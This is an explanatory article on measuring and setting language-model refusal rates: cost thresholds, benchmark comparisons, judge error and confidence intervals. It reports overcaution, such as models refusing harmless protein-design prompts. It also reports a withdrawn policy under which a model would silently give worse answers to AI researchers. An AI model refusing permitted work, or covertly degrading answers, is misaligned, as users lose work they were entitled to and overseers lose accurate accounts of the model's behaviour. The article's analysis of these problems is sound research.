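# Calibrating how often language models refuse: objectives beyond pairwise preference tuning

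## What a refusal rate is and how training produces it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. These assistants answer most requests and decline some. Refusal calibration, or rate calibration, means making the share of declined requests match a figure chosen in advance. A developer might ask for refusals on fewer than 1% of harmless requests and on more than 95% of harmful ones. The developer needs both targets, because a model can meet the first by answering everything and the second by refusing everything.

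### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines the request. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally as a function that takes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the model's output, and returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Its definition includes partial refusals, where the model does some of what the user asked and declines the rest. Other studies use different definitions. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, counts a response as an attempted answer if it commits to an answer, even if it also contains refusal language. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biology research prompts, counts a response as a refusal if the provider's content filter blocked it. This matches what the user experiences, but retraining the model without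 changing the filter probably won't change those cases. Researchers apply their definition to thousands of responses using a judge, which can be a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model.

Models refuse for two broad reasons, safety and lack of knowledge, which Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Their test prompts show how similar the two cases can be. When a user asks how to find someone's phone number, the model should decline for privacy if the person is real and the number is private, but if the person is fictional, there is no number to find. Von Recum and colleagues call the two groups "should not" and "cannot". The second group is broad. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) includes questions too vague to answer and requests to summarise a web page when the model has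 no web access.

Both kinds of refusal can end in much the same apology and statement that the model can't help, so a judge that returns only yes or no will count them together. If a test set of "harmless" requests includes some that the model can't answer reliably, the judge will count every proper admission of ignorance as excessive caution. A developer who cares about both kinds should put the unanswerable requests in a separate class with its own target, and have the judge record the reason for each refusal. Some refusals give no clear reason. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* labels these separately, as generic refusals.

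### From one response to a rate

Language models usually sample their responses, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities the network computes. A model can therefore refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful requests to each of several models 20 times, using five random seeds and four settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers.

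The refusal probability, q, is the chance that the model refuses a given request when it samples a response. For the copyrighted passage, an estimate of q averaged over the settings Larsen used is 0.5 if only outright refusals count and 0.85 if partial answers count as well. So q depends on the model, its settings and the definition of refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes a version of q without sampling by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each response on a fixed list of refusals, such as "I cannot". This sum leaves out any refusal that isn't on the list.

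A refusal rate is the average of q over a request distribution, which is the mix of requests being measured, such as a month of real traffic or a published test set. The same model will usually have different refusal rates on these two, because test sets tend to collect difficult cases, while ordinary traffic is mostly recipes, emails and code. In practice, the developer estimates the average by sampling one or more responses to each request, having the judge label them, and dividing the number of refusals by the total number of responses.

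### Three kinds of target

The simplest target fixes the overall refusal rate, a single number for the whole distribution. It leaves a great deal open. Take 100 requests, of which 90 are harmless and 10 harmful, and three imaginary models that each refuse exactly ten of them:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Overall rate | Rate on harmless | Rate on harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
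| X | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Y | 10 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Z | 5 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 10% | 5.6% | 50% |

X refuses exactly the requests it should, while Y refuses ten harmless requests and answers every harmful one. Their overall refusal rates are the same, but they refuse none of the same requests. *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset for reducing unnecessary refusals, includes a measure of this overlap, defined as the share of one model's refused requests that the other model also refuses. For X and Y, that share is zero.

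A second kind of target fixes one rate for each class of request. The benign refusal rate, B, also called over-refusal, is the refusal rate on harmless requests. The harmful-request refusal rate, H, is the refusal rate on requests that the model should decline. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, call a measured pair (B, H) an operating point and judge every change to a model by how it moves that point. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, use the same two quantities but call them the over-refusal rate and correct refusal rate. These targets need a second label, this one on the request, that records whether the model should refuse. Somebody has to assign that label according to a policy, and different policies will give different values of B and H for the same responses.

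A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request doesn't necessarily give harmful help. Its response may be confused, or may steer the user towards something safe. Zbib and colleagues therefore insist that H measures only refusal, and that harm in the remaining responses must be measured separately.

The third kind of target fixes q for each request. Two models can have the same B and H but different values of q for individual requests. Suppose that both have H = 90% on ten harmful requests. One refuses each request with probability 0.9, while the other always refuses nine of them and always answers the tenth. A user who sends any one of these requests to the first model ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the samples are independent). Retrying makes no difference with the second model. This difference matters a lot for a service that allows unlimited retries.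 A target for each request is also the hardest kind to check, because estimating each q requires many sampled responses to the same request.

Jain and colleagues start from the observation that users of the same model may also want different refusal rates, and different rates for different categories of request.

### The training steps that move the rate

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At this point it continues text but has no settled habit of answering or declining requests. Most of that habit comes from post-training, the further training that turns the model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training today into fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer.

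Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good responses to many requests, written by people or another model. Training raises the probability of those responses token by token. If an example is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and others that resemble it. Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that no separate model scores responses at this step, so the examples are the only guidance. Developers often add contrast examples, which pair a helpful answer with a harmless request that looks like one to refuse, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer.

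A reward model is a second network that gives each response a numerical score. It is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one request and a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to the other. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels. Refusals get high scores on the kinds of request where annotators tended to prefer them to answers.

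In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This combination of human preferences, a reward model and reinforcement learning is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from its own responses, including refusals. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the result of that check can replace the reward model's score.

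Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measuring both changes from the model's starting point. As Türkoğlu notes, the model writes no new responses during this training. The pairs come from a fixed dataset, and each pair records which response is better but not how often the model should refuse.

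None of these steps, in its standard form, takes a refusal rate as an input. The rate results from the mix of examples, the annotators' choices, and the length and strength of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the pipeline in production as a process that developers repeat with new preference data, new policies and new reward models, so a rate measured after one round applies to that version of the model.

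### How far training moves the model

Reinforcement learning from a reward model can go wrong if the language model drifts into responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores for them are unreliable. Developers guard against this with a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before the training step. In RLHF and DPO, this is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal of the reinforcement learning step as the average reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference model.

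The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Consider a single request on which the reference model refuses with probability 0.05. If training raises this to 0.125, the KL divergence on that request is at least about 0.04. Raising it to 0.95 takes the divergence to at least 2.65. (These figures count only the shift between refusing and answering; changes in the wording of the responses add to them.)

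β, the Greek letter beta, is the weight on staying close to the reference model. With β = 0.1 the move from 0.05 to 0.95 costs about 0.27 units of reward, and training will make the move if refusing earns enough to cover that. With β = 1 the cost is 2.65. A larger β therefore keeps the refusal probability nearer to where it started, whether or not the starting value was a good one.

Most methods for changing refusal are easier to describe in log-odds than in probabilities. If q is the probability of refusal, the log-odds are ln(q/(1 − q)). A refusal probability of 0.05 gives ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. Adding 1 gives −1.94, which converts back to a probability of 0.125. The same addition at q = 0.5 raises the probability to 0.73. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of every request therefore changes the probability little where the model almost never refuses and much more where refusal and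 compliance are about equally likely. The effect on the overall refusal rate depends on how many requests of each kind the distribution contains.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Rate calibration means making a refusal rate equal a chosen target. Statisticians and most machine-learning researchers use "calibration" alone to mean probability calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong. Probability calibration also depends on the distribution of inputs, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) stresses in its definition.

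Well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a target refusal rate, or vice versa. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.7 for being harmful, and 700 of them are. Its probabilities are well calibrated on these requests, but the refusal rate depends on the threshold the developer chooses. A developer who refuses everything that scores above 0.5 will refuse all 1,000, and one who sets the threshold at 0.8 will refuse none. A developer can also hit a target rate exactly with scores that are meaningless as probabilities, by adjusting the threshold until the count is right.

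Papers on refusal often use "calibration" in both senses within a few pages. Jain and colleagues write about calibrating refusal rates, then warn that the probability their model assigns to refusing "may not be perfectly calibrated" in the statistical sense. Chang and colleagues present a method for "refusal calibration" that includes a classifier whose scores they convert into probabilities with a standard statistical fit. The two senses are closest when a model refuses for lack of knowledge, because declining when it is unsure signals its confidence to users.

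### The order of the work

The developer first chooses a target. A usable target specifies the kind of rate, the figure, the request distribution, the definition of refusal and the settings under which the model will run. For example, the target might be B below 1% on last month's harmless traffic, with partial answers counted as answers, at the temperature used in the product. The developer then measures the current model, adjusts the training examples, the training objective, the reward or a threshold applied after training, and measures again with the same definition and judge.

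Zbib and colleagues describe a similar procedure in which the developer takes the first measurement before choosing a target. Either order works, as long as the target is set before anyone compares candidate interventions. Otherwise, developers may be tempted to pick the model that looks best and call its operating point the goal. The last measurement should use requests that were not part of training or of choosing between candidates. Zbib and colleagues also repeat it across training runs with different random seeds, across judges, and for each dialect and script that users write in. If the new operating point misses the target, the developer revises the intervention and keeps the same target.

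## Choosing the target rate

A model can wrongly refuse a harmless request, which leaves the user without an answer, or wrongly answer a harmful one, which may hurt someone else. Choosing a target rate means deciding how many mistakes of each kind to accept. Developers can do this by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake, or by capping one kind and reducing the other as far as possible.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

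Let a be the cost of refusing a harmless request, b the cost of answering a harmful one, and p the probability that a given request is harmful. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the model refuses, the expected cost is a(1 − p), because refusing is a mistake only when the request is harmless. If it answers, the expected cost is bp. Refusing is therefore cheaper when bp > a(1 − p), which rearranges to

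p > a/(a + b).

If answering a harmful request is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one (a = 1, b = 50), the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The model should then refuse a request that is 97% likely to be harmless.

This threshold is less strict than it sounds. Suppose that 0.2% of all requests are harmful. If the developer knows nothing else about a request, its odds of being harmful are 1 to 499, while the threshold is 1 to 50. The odds must rise about tenfold to reach the threshold, so the model should answer unless the request has features that are about ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

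The hardest value for the developer to set will probably be b. The harm depends on what the person could do with the answer and whether they could have found it elsewhere, and it varies widely between topics. At b = 10,000, which might suit help with a biological weapon, the threshold falls to 0.01%. A single b would be too strict for shoplifting or too lax for weapons, so it makes sense to set b separately for each category.

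The values of p also have to be calibrated in the statistical sense. If a classifier gives a score of 3% to requests that are harmful only 0.3% of the time, the rule will refuse all of them by mistake. The rule produces a threshold rather than a rate, so to find B and H, the developer applies the threshold to a labelled sample of requests and counts the refusals in each class.

### Capping refusals of harmless requests

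The other common rule is to set a maximum for B, such as 0.5%, and pick the model or threshold with the highest H within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Targets often take this form, probably because the developer can measure B and H and doesn't need to estimate a or b.

The cap still implies a view about costs. If a developer ranks all requests by p and refuses them from the highest down, the cost rule has them stop at p = a/(a + b), while the cap has them stop when harmless refusals reach 0.5%. If the cap is reached at p = 10%, the developer has in effect decided that answering a harmful request is only nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one. It helps to calculate this ratio before announcing a cap, because nobody may be willing to defend it.

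The two rules also respond differently to changes in traffic. If harmful requests become ten times as common, ambiguous requests are more likely to be harmful, so the model refuses more of them under the cost rule, whereas under the cap B does not change.

For the most serious harms, a developer may prefer to reverse the rule, requiring H to be at least, say, 95% and making B as low as possible. The last few points of H tend to raise B a lot, because the harmful requests that still get through look most like harmless ones. Zbib and colleagues measured this increase in B for five models in Arabic as H rose from 90% to 95%.

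### What a target means for a million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, 0.2% of them harmful. If its model has B = 0.5% and H = 98%, most people would consider that a good operating point.

| | Requests | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 998,000 | 4,990 | 993,010 |
| Harmful | 2,000 | 1,960 | 40 |

The model refuses 6,950 requests, and about 72% of them are harmless. The developer would not predict this from a test set with 1,000 requests of each class, where the same model would refuse 5 harmless requests and 980 harmful ones. B would have to fall below 0.2% for harmful requests to make up at least half of the refusals in real traffic.

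With a = 1 and b = 50, the weighted total of the mistakes in the table is 4,990 + (40 × 50) = 6,990. Raising H by one percentage point would catch 20 more harmful requests and reduce the total by 1,000. Lowering B by a tenth of a point would reduce it by 998. So with these weights and this traffic, raising H by one point is worth about as much as lowering B by a tenth of a point. Lowering B to 0.25% would be an improvement even if H fell to 97%, because the total would fall to 5,495.

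A single overall refusal rate is an especially poor target when harmful requests are this rare. Here it is 0.695%. If H fell from 98% to 49%, the overall rate would fall only to 0.597%, a change too small to alarm anyone monitoring it. If harmful requests doubled while the model stayed the same, the rate would rise to 0.89%. A developer committed to 0.695% would then have to make the model more permissive even though attempts to misuse it had increased.

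### A case from biology

*RefusalBench*, the test built on biology research prompts, shows a refusal rate that rose without any gain in catching risky requests. Researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence ran it on 19 models in May 2026. Its 141 prompts are grouped into 47 sets of three, and each set describes the same protein-design task for three targets: a human protein with no security concerns (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls (dual-use). Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a set should reflect the risk of the target. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt, and three other language models judged them.

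They summarised each model with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. J is 1 for a model that refuses all of the former and none of the latter, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Three successive versions of Claude Opus, a model made by the company Anthropic, gave these results:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
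| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

J fell by about 65% between the first and last versions, while dual-use refusals stayed at 100%. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and 21 of those were benign. It did not switch from refusing to answering on any prompt. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate in the panel, 94.6%, which left it with a J of 0.038. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, with an overall refusal rate of 46.3%.

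J is useful for spotting a change like this one, but a developer shouldn't adopt it as the target because it gives a point of B and a point of H the same weight. Under the cost rule, equal weighting is correct only when the share of harmful requests is a/(a + b), or about 2% with the costs above. In the million-request example, the share is a tenth of that, so a point of B matters ten times as much as a point of H.

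The study also warrants caution because its dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, so it isn't obvious that a good model would refuse them all. The researchers wrote a separate set of 15 prompts that aim at harm and have no medical or defensive purpose. The ranking changes a great deal when those are the class to refuse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from a J of 0.13 to 0.92, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini drops from 0.38 to 0.06. The Opus scores don't change, since all three versions refused everything in both sets.

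The results also reflect Anthropic's whole service, including its content filter. When the researchers repeated part of the test with other system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), the filter caused most of the refusals from the two Claude models they tried. The jump at Opus 4.7 could therefore come from a change to the filter rather than to the model's training.

The test is also small. The published 95% interval for Opus 4.7's benign refusal rate, 70.8% to 81.6%, treats 235 responses as independent, although they answer only 47 prompts. Using the number of prompts as the sample size widens the interval to roughly 64% to 89%. That is still far above 33%, so the increase looks real, at least for protein design under the main system prompt. The public *RefusalBench* leaderboard later added Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts and 100% of dual-use ones.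 The lower benign rate suggests a partial recovery, but two of the three judges had changed by then.

### What developers and evaluators publish

Anthropic and OpenAI release a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic tests harmful and benign requests separately. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. These unnecessary refusals mostly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. On requests that broke Anthropic's rules, Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%.

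More recent cards also report low over-refusal. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described over-refusal as very low on requests about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In July 2026 it placed Claude Opus 5 "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of recent models. The later Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused benign requests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused harmless ones more often. A model can therefore have a low benign refusal rate across all topics and a much higher one in a single field.

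OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different measure for harmful requests, the safe completion rate. A response passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid, whether or not the model refuses. OpenAI built the test from conversations in real traffic that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. For harmless requests, a chart of helpfulness against safety shows Astra ahead of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both.

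The choice of test prompts can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For one group of jailbreak tests in the system card, OpenAI explains that it designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to score lower. If OpenAI chose the cybersecurity prompts the same way, part of the gap reflects that choice.

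Independent evaluators try to give many models the same test. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five evaluations, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). One draws on Scale AI's *Fortress*, for which experts wrote more than 1,000 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, and paired each with a benign prompt. Another draws on OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. A sample of OR-Bench results released on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page comes from a simple classifier that looks for refusal phrases. Artificial Analysis also wrote its own evaluation, which checks whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques.

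The index score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis justifies this weighting by the severity of the harms, which it limited to those that almost everyone condemns. If the score is a simple weighted average, we can check the weighting with the cost rule. In traffic with 0.2% harmful requests, a point of H deserves more weight than a point of B only if answering a harmful request is more than 499 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That ratio is plausible for chemical weapons, but much less so for most requests a chat assistant declines. A developer who needs a target for ordinary traffic should look at the two rates separately.

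These numbers look alike, but each comes from a different count:

| Source | Harmless requests | Success on a harmful request | What was running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Benign requests on sensitive topics | A harmless response | The model without Fable 5.1's classifiers |
| OpenAI, Astra | Legitimate requests that are sensitive or easy to misread | A safe response, refusal or not | The model without system-level safeguards |
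| *RefusalBench* | Protein design on human proteins | A refusal | The provider's service, filters included |
| Artificial Analysis | Harmless versions of widely condemned requests | A refusal | Closed models as sold; open models without safety classifiers |

Benign refusal rates for the same model can differ widely between tests. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests in Anthropic's test and 32.9% in *RefusalBench*. Both figures may be accurate, because Anthropic's test covers many sensitive subjects, while *RefusalBench* covers only protein design. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user gets refused.

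The last column matters just as much. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the system card* explains that the two products are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. Mythos 5.1's low over-refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Fable 5.1's users are turned away. In the Safety Index, a gap between a closed model and an open one is partly due to the closed model's filters. Comparing them this way may be right for judging what a determined attacker could do, since anyone can run an open model without safeguards. But a business that puts its own filter in front of the open model will get different rates.

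Readers also can't safely compare one developer's scores across its system cards. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. It is safest to compare models in the same table, scored in the same run by the same judge. Even then, the judge's errors can be larger than a difference of a tenth of a percentage point.

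### Who should set the target

Someone has to choose a and b for the cost rule, and the people affected disagree about who that should be. The argument for letting the developer choose is based on b. When a model helps with a weapon or a fraud, the victims are usually strangers to the conversation, and neither the user nor the business that deployed the model has enough reason to consider the victims' losses. The developer also sees misuse across many customers. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, which no single customer would have the information to do.

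But the developer has interests of its own. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also announced limits on help with developing advanced language models, and it did not plan to tell users when these applied. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026) objected to a model that would silently give worse answers in order to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and he reports that the company withdrew the policy after researchers protested. The overall rate was tiny by any standard used so far, but the rate for the few affected organisations could have been very high. Degraded answers also wouldn't appear in a count of refusals. Users are told when the model's biology and cybersecurity filters act, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* was more tolerant of these, describing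 them as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights.

A business that deploys the model knows its own traffic. A homework service for children and a laboratory that designs proteins receive different shares of harmful requests, and a needless refusal harms them to different degrees. *RefusalBench* points out that in an automated laboratory, a refusal at any step stops the whole process. If the model refuses 5% of steps independently, a ten-step process will finish only about 60% of the time. The objection to letting the business choose the target rate is that it gains from a permissive setting while other people bear most of the risk.

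Users know what they want the answer for, and they bear the consequences of every false refusal. Calm Down Ben's *The Free Willy Test*, a humorous newsletter piece, tests models by asking for help with stealing the whale in a children's film. It complains that false refusals replace the user's request with the machine's judgement about what the user should want. A model that can't tell a film plot from a crime is making a real mistake, though one writer's irritation isn't evidence about rates.

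If users can choose a permissive setting, people with bad intentions can choose it too. Suppose that a tenth of the traffic in the million-request example comes from users who pick that setting, and that all the harmful requests come from this group. Harmful requests would then make up 2% of the traffic in that setting, just above the threshold of 1/51, so under the cost rule the choice of setting would be enough to justify a refusal. A user's stated purpose has the same weakness unless someone verifies it.

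These claims are easier to reconcile for some requests than for others. For harms that nearly everyone condemns, the developer can set a minimum H that no customer may lower. The Safety Index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. Businesses and users have a stronger claim to decide on those subjects. OpenAI already sets stricter limits on some topics for users it believes are under 18.

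How much a business can change the refusal rate depends on the model it buys. *RefusalBench* tested five models with four variations on the system prompt, including one that instructed the model to refuse when in doubt and one that described the user as a qualified researcher. Refusal rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points for the three models not made by Anthropic, but by at most 6.7 points for the two Claude models, which refused every borderline and dual-use prompt regardless of the instructions.

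## Measuring the rate and checking it after release

A refusal rate measured on a sample can be wrong because the requests were unrepresentative, because the judge mislabeled some responses, or by chance. Any of these errors can be larger than the change the developer hopes to detect, and the usual confidence interval accounts only for chance.

### Drawing the requests

The best source for estimating the benign refusal rate B is a random sample of real traffic with the harmful requests removed. Even rare harmful requests can inflate the estimate if they are left in. In the million-request service described earlier, a developer who treated all traffic as harmless would report a B of 0.7% when the true figure was 0.5%.

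A random sample of traffic usually contains too few harmful requests to estimate H precisely. A sample of 10,000 requests from that service would contain about 20 harmful ones, and if the model refused 19 of them, the 95% interval for H would run from 76% to 99%. Developers therefore collect harmful requests from flagged conversations or published test sets, and the H they measure applies to that collection.

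The test should use the product's own system prompt, filters and temperature. A temperature of zero makes results easier to repeat, but the model then gives only its most likely response, so the test can miss less likely refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that while a small model was being fine-tuned for safety, its probability of refusing an ordinary request about hurricanes reached about 10%. A test at temperature zero would probably have shown no refusals of that request.

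### Labelling the responses

The judge that uses the least compute searches each response for phrases such as "I cannot", so its accuracy depends on the list of phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a widely used list of 31 phrases with labels that two people gave to 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. Other lists flag too many responses as refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) searched for patterns that included "potentially dangerous", which can also appear in a helpful answer with a warning. In a check on 200 responses, the patterns flagged 50% as refusals, while human annotators flagged 35%.

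Guard classifiers are models trained to screen conversations, and some label refusals directly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one of these, WildGuard, agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of responses to XSTest, a test for over-refusal, while phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. Both figures exclude responses on which the annotators disagreed with each other, so they are probably somewhat too high.

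Other guard classifiers look for unsafe content, and a response can be safe without being a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared one of them, LlamaGuard-3, with phrase matching on versions of Google's Gemma model. LlamaGuard-3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates for the fine-tuned versions but a higher rate for the base model (3.2% against 0.4%), probably because a model without assistant training rarely uses stock refusal phrases. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made refusal classifiers may also miss refusals worded in a particular product's style.

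A general language model with written instructions is the most flexible judge. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), such a judge matched the human label on 95 of 100 responses. It also identified the stated reason for not complying in 72 of 77 cases, which helps developers separate safety refusals from admissions of ignorance. This kind of judge costs more to run than a phrase list. A small model fine-tuned for the job is another option, and the one in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed with the human labels about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other.

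Whichever judge the developer picks, it needs rules for responses that neither answer fully nor decline outright. Published rules differ:

| Study | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | Generic guidance that avoids usable detail | Refusal |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | On-topic reply to a harmful request, without usable detail | Refusal |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Clarifying question about a vague, harmless request | Ambiguous |
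| *BLINDSPOT* | Safe redirection of a prohibited request | Correct refusal |
| *BLINDSPOT* | Needless restriction that spoils a permitted task | Over-refusal |

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) put its rules in a document and tested the judge on 100 responses before labelling the rest. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on long tasks, also checked what the agent had done with its tools, because an agent can write a cautious reply after sharing a restricted file.

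Storing the detailed label and calculating the rate afterwards is safest, because a change in the definition of refusal then doesn't require new labels. Borderline responses need the most human checking. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that estimates of harmful compliance depended strongly on the judge when outputs were borderline.

### Putting an interval on the rate

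Suppose that a model refuses 5 of 1,000 harmless requests and the target is a B below 1%. The textbook interval, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), runs from 0.06% to 0.94%, which suggests that the model meets the target. That formula is unreliable here because five refusals are too few for its normal approximation. The Wilson interval works better for small counts:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

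Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of independent requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives an interval of 0.21% to 1.17%, so the model may not meet the target. If the model refused 10 of 2,000 requests, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would end at 0.92%, which is low enough to meet the target.

When a model refuses none of n independent requests, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on its refusal rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of no refusals is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 0.1% after 3,000 requests with no refusals, and about 3% after 100. For 3,000 requests, the Wilson interval ends slightly higher, at 0.13%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

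These formulas assume that every response is independent. Ten responses to one request aren't, because a request that the model refuses once is one that it will probably refuse again. If a developer draws m requests and samples k responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is

(V₁ + V₂/k)/m,

where V₁ is the variance of the refusal probability between requests and V₂ is the average variance of repeated responses to the same request. More samples per request reduce only the second part. Take traffic in which 1% of requests have a refusal probability of 0.5 and the rest are never refused. With 1,000 requests and one response to each, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. Ten responses to each bring it down to 0.17 points, while 10,000 requests with one response each would bring it down to 0.07.

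The same correction can be written as a design effect, 1 + ρ(k − 1), which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey statistics. Here k is the number of responses per request, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same request. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent responses. In the example ρ is about 0.5, so 10,000 responses to 1,000 requests are equivalent to about 1,800 independent responses. If 3,000 responses to 300 requests contain no refusals, ρ cannot be estimated, and the cautious upper limit on the refusal rate is 3/300, or 1%.

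Requests can also depend on each other, for instance when they come from one template or one user. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error that accounts for this by adding the correlations within each group. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated mental-health patients, treating 28,800 responses as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small. Clustered standard errors are also too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups for small tests.

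### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of real answers that it labels as answers. The observed rate combines the refusals it catches with the answers it mislabels:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

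If the observed rate is 3% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 responses, the judge would correctly flag 102 of about 114 real refusals and wrongly flag 198 answers, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The same judge understates high rates. An observed H of 88% means a true H of about 97.7%, and a model that refused every harmful request would appear to refuse only 90% of them.

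The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²,

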